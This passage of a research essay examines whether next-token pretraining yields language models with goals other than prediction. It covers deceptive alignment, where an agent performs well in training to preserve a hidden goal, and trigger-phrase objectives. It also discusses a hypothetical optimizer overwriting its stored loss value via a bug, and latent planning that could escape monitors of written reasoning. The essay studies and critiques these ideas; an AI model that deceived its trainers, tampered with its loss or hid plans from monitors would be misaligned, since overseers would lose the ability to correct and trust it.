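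Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues reject the simulator of single humans on similar grounds. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model can't predict an author in isolation. In a chess forum, for example, a reply depends on the game under discussion and on what the other person just wrote. This counts against a model that simulates one isolated author at a time. However, they also expect a model to simulate distant parts of the world less carefully than an author's immediate surroundings, because the extra detail improves predictions less and less. Simulating people along with their surroundings therefore differs only in degree from simulating the world with most of the detail around people. Ruling out the simulator of single humans also tells us little about objectives, since both kinds of model would represent the goals of the people they predict.

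The last elimination, which rules out an agent that optimizes a proxy, matters most for the question of objectives. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues accept that a proxy is plausible early in training, but argue that prediction is simple enough for further training to close the gap between the proxy and accuracy. This argument is less secure than the other three because it depends on how often ordinary text contains cases where the proxy and accuracy differ.

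They regard the first two of the five remaining structures as agents that seek a good score, and the last two as more direct ways of producing predictions. They are unsure which of the two direct predictors is more likely, and they expect that only research into models' internals can settle it. The deceptive agent is the only one of the five whose goal isn't some form of prediction.

### Must an agent with another goal be deceptive?

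Deceptive alignment means performing well in training only as a means to some other, longer-term goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a 3-by-3 grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It knows that it will get five attempts and that training can change it only after the first and second. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the other three. The agent therefore reaches B more often if it first behaves as though it had the goal that training rewards.

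A language model could be deceptive in this way without making any false statements. A model with the goal of making more paperclips could still assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the weak player's possible moves, with the usual loss of 0.90. It would do so because gradient descent would alter it if its predictions were worse. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues accept that behavioural tests can't rule this out, since a deceptively aligned model could show whatever behaviour the testers hoped to see.

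They argue that deception is the main way for an agent to do well at next-token prediction if prediction isn't its goal. The argument is short, and it helps to spell out the steps:

1. The model is an agent that chooses its outputs according to how well they serve its goal.
2. Its outputs are accurate predictions of the training text.
3. Accurate predictions must therefore serve its goal. If they didn't, the agent would choose other outputs and lose accuracy, as the chess system did when it tried to win.
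4. If the goal isn't prediction, accurate predictions can serve it only as a means.
5. The main thing that accurate predictions can do for an unrelated goal is to keep the model from being changed or discarded during training.

The conclusion is that such an agent must be deceptively aligned. The reasoning is sound for a goal such as winning at chess, which would regularly affect the predictions, but several steps are weaker than they seem.

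One weakness is that the third step applies only to the training text. A model could have the goal of predicting accurately unless a particular phrase appears, and of doing something else when it does. If the phrase never occurs in training, the model loses no accuracy, and it doesn't need to know that it is in training or conceal anything. The loss can't rule out such an objective, which resembles that of the agent that goes to red objects instead of doors. The best reason to doubt that a model would learn it is that the exception makes the goal more complicated without improving accuracy in training, but that argument relies on training favouring simple objectives.

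The third step also assumes that the agent's goal ranks one output above another. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 paper, discusses why this can fail. If a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it runs, running at random serves its goal of getting cheese as well as any other plan. Similarly, a model that cared about paperclips but saw no connection between its predictions and paperclips would regard all predictions as equally good. Something else, such as a trained habit of predicting accurately, would have to determine the output. With such a habit, the model would lose no accuracy, and it wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

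However, such a goal would never affect the output, so the loss would not preserve it, and gradient descent could overwrite it while improving something else. It is also hard to see why training would produce it in the first place.

The fifth step leaves out mistaken beliefs. In their 2019 classification, Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Similarly, a language model that wanted paperclips might predict accurately because it believed that accurate predictions directly produced them. This model would treat prediction as a means to another goal without trying to survive training. Its good behaviour would last only as long as the false belief, and a model should hold fewer such beliefs as it gets better at predicting the world, so this possibility is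 more plausible for weak models than for strong ones.

### Is the model one agent with one goal?

The first step in the argument is the most doubtful for a base model. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues stated explicitly that they were assuming a model that searches will have a coherent objective. They thought this assumption was reasonable but were unsure whether search was necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

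An objective other than prediction can survive training without deception if it belongs to a component that doesn't control the model's output. For example, the objective of a chess search inside a predictor isn't prediction, but the search doesn't reduce the model's accuracy as long as the rest of the network determines how much weight its answer gets. The search persists because the rest of the network uses its results, not because it plans to survive training.

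Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues could accept all this, since they are concerned with a goal that governs the whole model. Their best reason to expect some central optimizer is that a predictor has limited computing power. A model predicting tomorrow's posts on an internet forum can't simulate the entire world, so it has to decide which parts to model carefully. They conclude that any competent predictor will be a mesa-optimizer in some capacity.

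That conclusion seems too strong, because learned rules of thumb could also allocate effort. Attention, for example, already gives some parts of the context more weight than others without comparing alternative plans. If the model did search over what to compute, the search would naturally score options by how much they improved the prediction. Limited computing power is therefore a reason to expect an optimizer with a predictive objective, but no particular reason to expect one with a different objective.

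None of the characters that a base model plays is a good candidate for the single agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which asks what in a language model could count as an individual mind, rejects the characters a model plays as "too fleeting, too numerous, and too shallow." It reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that one can recognize again on another occasion, and it suggests that many of the characters a model can play don't meet that standard. On this account, further training can give one persona, the helpful assistant, a privileged position, but a base model has no equivalent.

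It may also be a mistake to look for a goal at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose goal in most situations can reasonably be guessed to be feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. Researchers have no comparable list for language models and disagree about whether the models have drives. The paper mentions reducing training loss as an obvious candidate but questions whether such an abstract goal would work as a psychological drive. This objection applies as much to the loss-minimizing agent as to the deceptive agent. It is weaker against the two direct predictors, which only need to make accurate predictions, not value them.

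Hubinger has become more confident that pretraining doesn't produce agents with goals of their own. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that a purely predictive loss should give "a predictor, not an agent", even in the limit, and that this has held up as developers have trained much larger models. He now puts the chance that scaling up pretraining alone causes a catastrophic problem at 1–5%, down from 5–10%.

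This track record is limited evidence because, as the argument about deception implies, a capable deceptive model would also have looked like a predictor. It is better evidence against clumsier agents, since a model that pursued its own goal and hid it badly would have made visibly worse predictions, and training would have corrected them.

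## Does next-token training make a model care only about the next token?

Pretraining scores a model on one token at a time, but it still teaches the model to take later tokens into account. Predicting the next word often requires considering the words that will follow it, and training also rewards computation at one position that improves predictions only at a later position. This is relevant to a learned optimizer's objective because two of the agents that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues kept on their list differ in whether they care about later tokens. One minimizes the loss on its next token, and the other might accept a worse prediction now to improve its total accuracy.

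### Two kinds of myopia

The 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A model is cognitively myopic if it doesn't think about the future at all, and value-myopic if it cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction.

Predicting a grandmaster's next move requires some idea of how the opponent might reply, so pretraining pushes a model away from cognitive myopia. The model might still be value-myopic, looking ten moves ahead only to get the next token right.

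Value myopia interests safety researchers because it seems to rule out deceptive alignment. In the earlier example, the agent on the 3-by-3 grid went to corner A twice so that it could then go to corner B three times. An agent that didn't value later attempts would have no reason to do this. If next-token loss reliably produced value-myopic models, that would be a good argument that an optimizer inside a base model wouldn't scheme. But training doesn't favour value myopia, because of how a transformer shares information between positions.

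### How later tokens shape earlier computation

At each position in a passage, every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Attention lets the model use hidden states from earlier positions at later ones. So its computation at the word "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" can affect its prediction there and every later prediction in the passage.

Training minimizes the total loss over the passage. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, work out the consequences by imagining that each position has its own copy of the parameters, with θᵢ at position i. The loss at position j depends on the copies at positions 1 to j, so the total loss is

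$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j)$$

In a real transformer all the copies are the same, so the gradient adds up the slopes for every copy:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Here i is the position where a computation happens and j is the position where the loss falls. A passage of three tokens gives six terms. In three of them i equals j, and these terms adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there. The other three link position 1 to the losses at positions 2 and 3, and position 2 to the loss at position 3. Wu and colleagues call these the off-diagonal terms, because they lie off the diagonal in a grid of i against j. They adjust the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction, even if the earlier prediction does not improve.

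Induction heads depend on this kind of preparation. To copy the word that followed an earlier "Harry", the model must have recorded at that word's position that the previous token was "Harry". This record does little to improve the prediction at that position, but it helps when "Harry" appears again.

The off-diagonal terms don't affect every part of the model. Later positions can read the hidden states that enter the last layer, but not the last layer's output at earlier positions. That output therefore affects only the loss at its own position, and training pushes it towards the best next-token probabilities that the available information allows. Any sacrifice of next-token accuracy for the sake of later tokens has to happen in earlier layers, through the information they pass to the last one.

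### A small model of the trade-off

A commenter on the essay illustrates this with a model that has only three components. The data consist of triples (x, z₁, z₂). A component f reads x and produces a summary of it. From this summary, g₁ predicts z₁, and g₂ predicts z₂ using both the summary and the true z₁. A shared f makes sense because both predictions require some interpretation of x. Training uses two gradients:

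$$\nabla_{f,\,g_1}\; \ell\big(z_1,\; g_1(f(x))\big) \qquad\qquad \nabla_{f,\,g_2}\; \ell\big(z_2,\; g_2(f(x), z_1)\big)$$

The loss on z₁ updates f and g₁, and the loss on z₂ updates f and g₂. Since the loss on z₂ never changes g₁, training pushes g₁ to be value-myopic. The commenter imagines that x is a whole number, z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ is the one after it. Suppose g₂ is too weak to compute Fibonacci numbers from scratch. For x = 10, g₁ could help by answering 55.0000000000034 instead of 55. The final digits give the previous Fibonacci number, 34, so g₂ would only have to add 34 and 55 to get 89. Training doesn't push g₁ to do this, because the extra digits make its own answer worse and g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data, not g₁'s answer. Even if g₂ did receive g₁'s answer, the loss on z₂ still wouldn't update g₁.

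The component f is different because both losses update it. Suppose x contains two independent fair coin flips, a and b. Let z₁ match a 90% of the time, and let z₂ always equal b. If f can pass on only one of the two flips, the losses are:

| What f passes on | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| b | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| both, if it has room | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

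With room for one flip, training leads f to pass b on. This leaves g₁ guessing at random, although f could have given it a 90% chance of being right. So the model gives up accuracy on the first token to gain more on the second. The 50–50 prediction from g₁ is still the best possible given what it receives.

The sacrifice disappears when f has room for both flips. Other commenters on the essay make the same point about real models, where an intermediate computation has to serve both the next token and, say, the twentieth only because the model's capacity is limited. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and hidden states of a fixed size, so its capacity is always limited to some extent. Measuring how much accuracy the model gives up requires experiments.

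### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers had already found that they could often predict later words from a model's hidden state at an earlier word. Wu and colleagues describe two explanations for this. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with later tokens even though it is useless for the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results happen to be useful later too.

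Work done for future tokens is easy to confuse with a breadcrumb. The essay's example of such work is a model looking up where the Eiffel Tower is. Experiments on how language models store facts suggest that this happens as soon as the name appears, although the next word is very likely "is". But some sentences continue "in Paris" straight away, so the lookup also helps a little with the next token and could be a breadcrumb.

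To separate the explanations, Wu and colleagues trained models without the off-diagonal terms. When a position reads an earlier hidden state, their procedure treats that state as a fixed input and sends no correction back through it. A model trained this way can still use whatever earlier positions computed, but training never rewards those positions for being useful later. Such a model is myopic if its parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

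$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

A model with parameters $\tilde\theta$ is myopic if, when the past has been computed with $\tilde\theta$, no other parameters at the current position would predict the current token better on average. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model of the same design can reach. A large gap means that good performance requires pre-caching. Wu and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges to a myopic model under some regularity conditions. Real networks don't satisfy one of these conditions, strong convexity, which means roughly that the loss surface is a single bowl.

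They first used an artificial task in which pre-caching is very valuable. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p. If the flip is 0, the right answer is just xₙ. If it is 1, the right answer is

$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$$

A model can compute sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, even though it doesn't need the value for its answer at that position, and add up the stored values later. Otherwise it has to compute the sum from ten raw numbers at once, which is hard for the two-layer transformers that Wu and colleagues used.

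With p = 0.3, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.0030 and the myopic model 1.03. A model that always answers zero gets 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. The ordinary model pre-cached the sines even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine. It reached a loss of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. Wu and colleagues also tested the ordinary model's hidden states with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity off a hidden state. After the first layer, the probes could recover the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier ones. After the second layer, they could recover the earlier sines too, as one would expect if the model computes each sine early and collects the results afterwards.

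This experiment shows that transformers learn to pre-cache when they can't do the task otherwise, but not how often ordinary text requires pre-caching.

### How much pre-caching happens on real text

Wu and colleagues next trained several versions of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on web text cut into passages of 64 tokens.

| Version | How it uses earlier positions | Loss |
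|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training shapes earlier positions to help later ones | 3.28 |
| Myopic | It can read earlier positions, but training never shapes them to be useful | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | It reads the hidden states of a frozen ordinary model and works only on the next token | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | It sees only the current token | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is about 0.12 nats. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by about 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94%. So most of what earlier positions contribute in this model looks like breadcrumbs, meaning information computed to predict the next token that also helps predict later ones.

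The locally myopic version gives a more direct measure of the trade-off between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. It benefits from the ordinary model's preparation without doing any itself. It does better than the ordinary model by only 0.02 nats, so GPT-2 small seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. The myopic model, by contrast, beat the ordinary one at the very start of a passage, where there is no past to use, and then quickly fell behind.

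These gaps could be different in the models people use today, because passages of 64 tokens leave little room for preparation to help and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. The essay describes informal experiments with four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The disadvantage of myopia was minimal at the smallest size and grew with size, but the essay gives no figures and cautions against treating the result as strong evidence.

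Wu and colleagues found the same trend in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They continued training models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million short passages, with and without the off-diagonal terms. The gap between the two versions grew steadily from the 70-million-parameter model upwards and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so myopic training had to undo the preparation they had learned and replace it using a fairly small amount of text. Part of the gap may reflect incomplete retraining, particularly in larger models, which had more to undo. The direction of the trend seems believable, but its size is less certain.

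They also tracked the gradient during the original training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The part that improves the current prediction was consistently larger than the part that improves later ones. A passage of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms, which link a computation to the current prediction, and 2,016 off-diagonal terms, which link it to a later one. The effect of an early computation on any one later prediction must therefore usually be small, or the effects must partly cancel.

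Pre-caching is clearer in arithmetic than in prose. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. In a second test, with numbers of up to five digits, they padded each number with zeros to ten digits instead of five. With the extra padding, the ordinary model improved, reaching 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Predicting the next padding zero takes almost no computation, so the ordinary model could use those positions to work on the product. Training didn't reward the myopic model for doing this, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

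### Why training can reward planning too weakly

The off-diagonal terms help only if an earlier position could have prepared something that a later prediction needs. Teacher forcing often removes that need by supplying the true earlier tokens.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studies a puzzle in which this happens. The model receives a star-shaped graph as a shuffled list of links, along with the centre node and the node at the end of one arm. It has to write out that arm, for example 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Only the first step from the centre requires planning. To choose 12, the model has to trace the links back from 2 through 59 and 6. After that, it can look up the link from 12 to 6, then the link from 6 to 59, and so on. In training, the model always receives the true previous node, so these lookups work even if its own first choice would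 have been wrong.

Training therefore gives the model many tokens for which simple lookup is enough and only one for which planning helps. Standard language models trained in the usual way chose the right arm no more often than chance, even on a graph of nine nodes. Frydenlund shows that small changes make the puzzle learnable with the same kind of model and training, so Bachmann and Nagarajan, who devised the puzzle, went too far in taking the failure as a sign of a basic flaw in next-token prediction. One change is to hide some of the earlier nodes during training, so that the model sometimes has to follow several links to predict the next node. This teaches it parts of the backward search that it needs for the first step. The models still struggle as the graphs get larger.

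Next-token training thus rewards preparation and planning, but how strongly depends on the text. One might expect a model to first learn to plan where planning is easy and often lowers the loss, and the evidence from real language models broadly fits this.

### Planning a word before writing it

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two parts of planning. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word, and this representation causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. If a probe can predict a later word from a hidden state, that doesn't establish either part, because the model might not use that information. For example, if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later tokens are easy to predict even though it does no planning.

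The best-known example of both parts comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose work Hanna and Ameisen describe. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line about hunger like "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of "rabbit" that influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it. Altering such representations changed both the ending and the words before it.

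Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in five openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test uses 458 sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

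Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see how the models did this. These auxiliary networks re-express part of a model's computation as features, which are mostly inactive and tend to respond to one concept each. In the largest model, a feature for accountants activated features that favour "an". Switching off such planning features in cases where a model had been right made it less likely to choose "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had been wrong made it much more likely to choose "an". This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have an incomplete version of the mechanism. Changing the features had almost no effect where the right answer was "a", the more common article, which a model can choose by default.

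The smaller models failed even though they could work out the later word. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they could subtract correctly and still write that there "are 1 dog".

All five models had received instruction tuning, further training on examples of instructions followed well, so the planning might have come from that. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also tested the base versions. These did slightly better on "a" and "an", which suggests that pretraining is enough for this kind of planning. The instruction-tuned versions did much better on "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the data explains the difference, since "a" and "an" sentences look like ordinary text while instruction tuning emphasizes mathematics. But they examined the features only in the instruction-tuned models.

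### Rhymes and longer plans

The Qwen-3 models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features do affect the choice of a later word, which is forward planning.

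To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the second lines that the models had written with and without this change, then had the models fill it in with the new rhyme still in effect. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the lines written with the new rhyme in place didn't set it up any better. The models usually seem to write most of the second line without adapting it much to its ending, then take the rhyme from the end of the first line. Short phrases were sometimes an exception. For example, strengthening a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night", where the first two words prepare for the third. But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs in this experiment were coherent, contained the intended word and had adapted the words before it.

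In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked at which token a model represents the rhyme it will use. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, but did not state whether the models were base or instruction-tuned. Linear probes could often read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break between the two rhyming lines, and more easily in larger models. But in ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

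Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect. Replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in most models, so they apparently look back at that word when producing the rhyme. In Gemma, five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break account for about 90% of the effect at the line break.

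The Gemma result rests on only five pairs of prompts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. But the contrast with the other models is large, which means that being able to read a future rhyme from a model's hidden state is poor evidence that the model uses it there. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the rhyme at the line break and the smaller Gemma model did.

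Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it takes substantial resources and because teacher forcing weakens the incentive for it. If a model fails to predict "an", it is penalized for that one token, then receives the true "an" and can continue with "accountant". They expect models trained on their own outputs to face more pressure to plan, because a poor word choice then affects everything after it.

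### What planning implies about the objective

Backward planning is evidence against cognitive myopia, but it is compatible with value myopia. The writer of a sentence chose "an" because "accountant" was coming, so a model that works out the coming word predicts "an" better, which lowers the loss on "an" itself. Training without any off-diagonal terms would therefore still favor learning this. The rabbit couplet is similar, since a poet who has a rhyme in mind chooses words that lead up to it, and predicting those words requires some idea of the rhyme.

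The evidence against value myopia comes from pre-caching, where the model does something that doesn't help with the current token. The sine and multiplication experiments show it clearly, and the gap on real text shows it more weakly. Gemma storing the rhyme at the line break might be another case, since the next word usually doesn't reveal the rhyme. But the rhyme might also help a little in predicting that word, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

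Pre-caching improves accuracy over the whole passage, so of the two agents on Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' list, the evidence slightly favors the one that maximizes long-run accuracy. But a model needn't contain either agent to pre-cache. The off-diagonal terms can train a model to store useful information without representing total accuracy as a goal, just as they can train the record-keeping that induction heads rely on. The evidence therefore fits the two direct predictors on the list equally well.

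This planning also gives no sign of a goal beyond the text. In all these experiments the planned word depended on the passage. The carrot line led to "rabbit", financial records led to "accountant", and a different rhyme in the first line led to a different ending. A goal of the model's own should push its predictions in the same direction across many unrelated passages. Pre-caching gives the model no reason to choose words that make later ones easier to predict, because during pretraining the later words come from a fixed text. Pre-caching also helps only within text that the model processes together, so the off-diagonal terms link documents only if training puts them in the same sequence.

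Developers could try to enforce value myopia by training without the off-diagonal terms. Wu and colleagues suggest that this might make models easier to interpret, since every computation would then help predict the next token. However, the loss of accuracy appears to grow with model size, so the method is least attractive for the largest models, which cause the most concern. According to the essay, training a model for a myopic goal also doesn't ensure that the model's own objective is myopic.

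Latent planning is still a capability that matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen note that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning. They found little complex planning of this sort in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with model size.

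## Does training reward a model for making the world easier to predict?

A model could lower its loss on later tokens by preparing for them, as in pre-caching, or by making them easier to predict. A weather forecaster who controlled the clouds, for example, could get a perfect record by making it rain every day. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for making text easier to predict, because the text already exists before the model predicts any of it.

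*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls the relevant property consequence-blindness, which means that a model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects, such as what would happen if someone read them. Its prediction for each token depends only on how likely that token is in the training text. Such a model can still work out a word several tokens away and store information that only helps with later predictions.

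A consequence-blind model has no reason to gather resources or avoid being shut down as a means to another goal, but it will still write schemes when it predicts what a schemer would write.

### A first token that would make the second one easy

Suppose a training set consists of web pages with two tokens each. One page in ten reads "Error 404". The rest begin with "The", followed by one of 100 equally common words. After "Error" the second token is certain, so the best possible loss is zero. After "The" the best possible average loss is ln 100, about 4.61.

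A model that wanted easy second tokens might put a probability of 0.9 on "Error" instead of 0.1. The average losses would be:

| Probability of "Error" as the first token | Loss on the first token | Loss on the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the true frequency | 0.33 | 4.14 | 4.47 |
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 4.14 | 6.23 |

The second column of losses doesn't change, because under teacher forcing the model receives the true first token whatever it predicted. That token is "The" nine times out of ten. The bias therefore raises the model's loss by 1.76 nats, with no later reduction to offset it.

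The result would be different if the model's own first token replaced the true one and the second token came from a page that began with the model's token. If the model started an error page 90% of the time, the average loss on the second token would fall to 0.46 and the total to 2.54. Training would then reward steering, provided that it used the loss on the second token to adjust how the model chose the first.

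The same holds in the commenter's model with the components f, g₁ and g₂. Both losses update the shared component f, but it is still consequence-blind. This is only because g₂ receives the true z₁. If g₂ received g₁'s answer instead, the loss on z₂ would train f to steer g₁ toward answers that help g₂.

### Influence without credit

Even if a model could affect its training data, ordinary training might not encourage it to. Let D be the distribution that the text comes from, and suppose that it depends on the model's parameters θ. If ℓ is the loss on a text w, the average loss then has a gradient with two parts:

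$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim D_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim D_\theta}\big[\ell_\theta(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log D_\theta(w)\big]$$

The first part changes the predictions to fit the text, while the second changes which texts appear, making those with a low loss more common. The second part is zero in pretraining on a fixed body of text, because D doesn't depend on θ. Even if D did depend on θ, supervised learning (training on examples with known right answers) would leave out the second part, because it treats each batch of examples as given.

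Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, explains this in terms of which parts of a network get credit. A network might answer one question slightly badly in a way that makes the next much easier. Training on the easy question then reinforces the parts that answered it well, while the parts that made it easy receive only the penalty for the bad answer. Demski allows that the same parts might do both jobs by chance, but he considers this fragile because other parts could learn to answer the easy question without incurring the penalty, and they would gradually take over.

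The argument is weaker if the network contains a learned optimizer. Demski notes that the gradients might then all pass through one coherent structure, which other parts of the network couldn't undercut as easily because they would lack the information to exploit its strategy. He also points out that an optimizer could give short-sighted answers throughout training and still have longer-term values.

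A comment on *Partial Agency* describes an optimizer whose objective is to minimize the loss value stored in the computer's memory. It would predict well as long as that was the best way to lower the value. If it became capable enough, it might instead output a string that exploits a bug and overwrites the value. Another commenter replies that a learned objective is more likely to be simple to specify in terms of the model's inputs, and that specifying a location in memory requires a complicated model of the computer. The first commenter answers that simpler objectives would lead to worse predictions on sufficiently varied data. Neither offers evidence. The scenario also requires an optimizer that already has an objective defined over a physical quantity, so it is a possible consequence of a learned objective, not something that next-token loss encourages.

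### A test for steering

In 2022, two researchers looked for steering in GPT-3 and in four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had made by further training versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. They told each model to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B. In a typical prompt, one answer was abusive and repeated conspiracy theories, and the other was a friendly greeting. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two labels, reasoning that because the labels themselves are harmless, a model that avoided the abusive answer's label must be anticipating the words that would follow it.

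Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably avoided the abusive answer. The base models chose each answer about equally often, and so did the InstructGPT models when the two answers were of the same kind. The test's more than 1,000 prompts combined only about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent prompts would be.

The researchers later concluded that the result didn't establish what they had hoped, because a model that considers only the next token could learn to avoid any label that stands next to abusive text in the prompt. They proposed comparing prompts where the model only has to name a label with prompts where it has to repeat the whole answer, for example after a coin flip decides which answer to say. A model that anticipates its own later words should avoid the abusive answer more strongly when it has to repeat the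 whole answer.

A positive result would also be hard to interpret. If a prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, accurate prediction alone should steer the text away from offensive answers. In that case, the steering would be the behavior of the character being predicted.

One critic objected that the distinction between predicting one token and predicting several disappears for an accurate predictor. Next-token loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. For two tokens, the loss splits exactly:

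$$-\log p(x_1, x_2) = -\log p(x_1) - \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

The true probabilities minimize the expected value of the left side and of each term on the right. A model that minimizes its loss over both tokens therefore gives "Error" a probability of 0.1, the same probability it would give if it minimized its loss on the first token alone.

This objection seems right, even for models with limited capacity. In the earlier example with two coin flips, f had room for only one flip, so g₁ had to guess. That made the first prediction less informed, but it didn't bias it towards values of z₁ that would make z₂ easy to predict. A bias towards easy continuations would therefore need an explanation other than next-token loss.

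One proposed test would look directly for a tilt towards predictable text. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and on one occasion a strange symbol follows it, then a long run of the letter "a", which is very easy to predict. A model that steers towards predictable text would give the symbol a probability well above 1 in 10,000 after "this". The test would be difficult to run because someone would have to search an enormous training set for such cases.

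### Forecasts that people act on

A model trained to predict the next token of old text can't influence that text, but many forecasts affect the events they are about. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, in which the belief that the bank will fail makes it fail. Forecasts can also be self-negating, as when people avoid a disaster because of a warning. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) contrasts markets, which respond to forecasts, with icebergs, which don't respond to a ship's captain.

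Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an AI forecaster how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer and act on it. If B is the event that the startup succeeds and A is everything known about it, a forecast p is self-consistent when

$$P(B \mid A,\ \text{answer} = p) = p$$

In Heitzig's example this has three solutions. Announcing 0.1 discourages everyone enough to make the chance of success 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 also makes it 0.8, but that solution is unstable. All three forecasts would be correct, so correctness doesn't determine which one to give.

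Accuracy can still favour one self-consistent forecast over another. A self-consistent forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.33, while one of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. If the optimistic solutions were 0.6 and 0.7, their losses would be 0.67 and 0.61, and the forecast of 0.1 would score best. A forecaster that compared answers by their eventual score would then tell the founder that she will probably fail, because a company with a 10% chance of success is easier to predict than one with a 60% or 70% chance.

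Such a forecaster wouldn't even have to be self-consistent. Suppose that announcing 0.05 makes the chance of success 0.07. The forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected loss is 0.26, lower than the 0.33 for the correct forecast of 0.1. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, warn more generally that a predictor can be open to criticism even if its predictions have been accurate.

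### What would make a predictor choose

Demski's 2019 series also contains a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which people argue about a powerful prediction machine. An intern worries that several forecasts could be self-fulfilling and that the machine would have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician replies that the machine's learning algorithm only moves its outputs towards what it has observed. It doesn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts, and it might never settle on one. It could just as well go in circles or wander.

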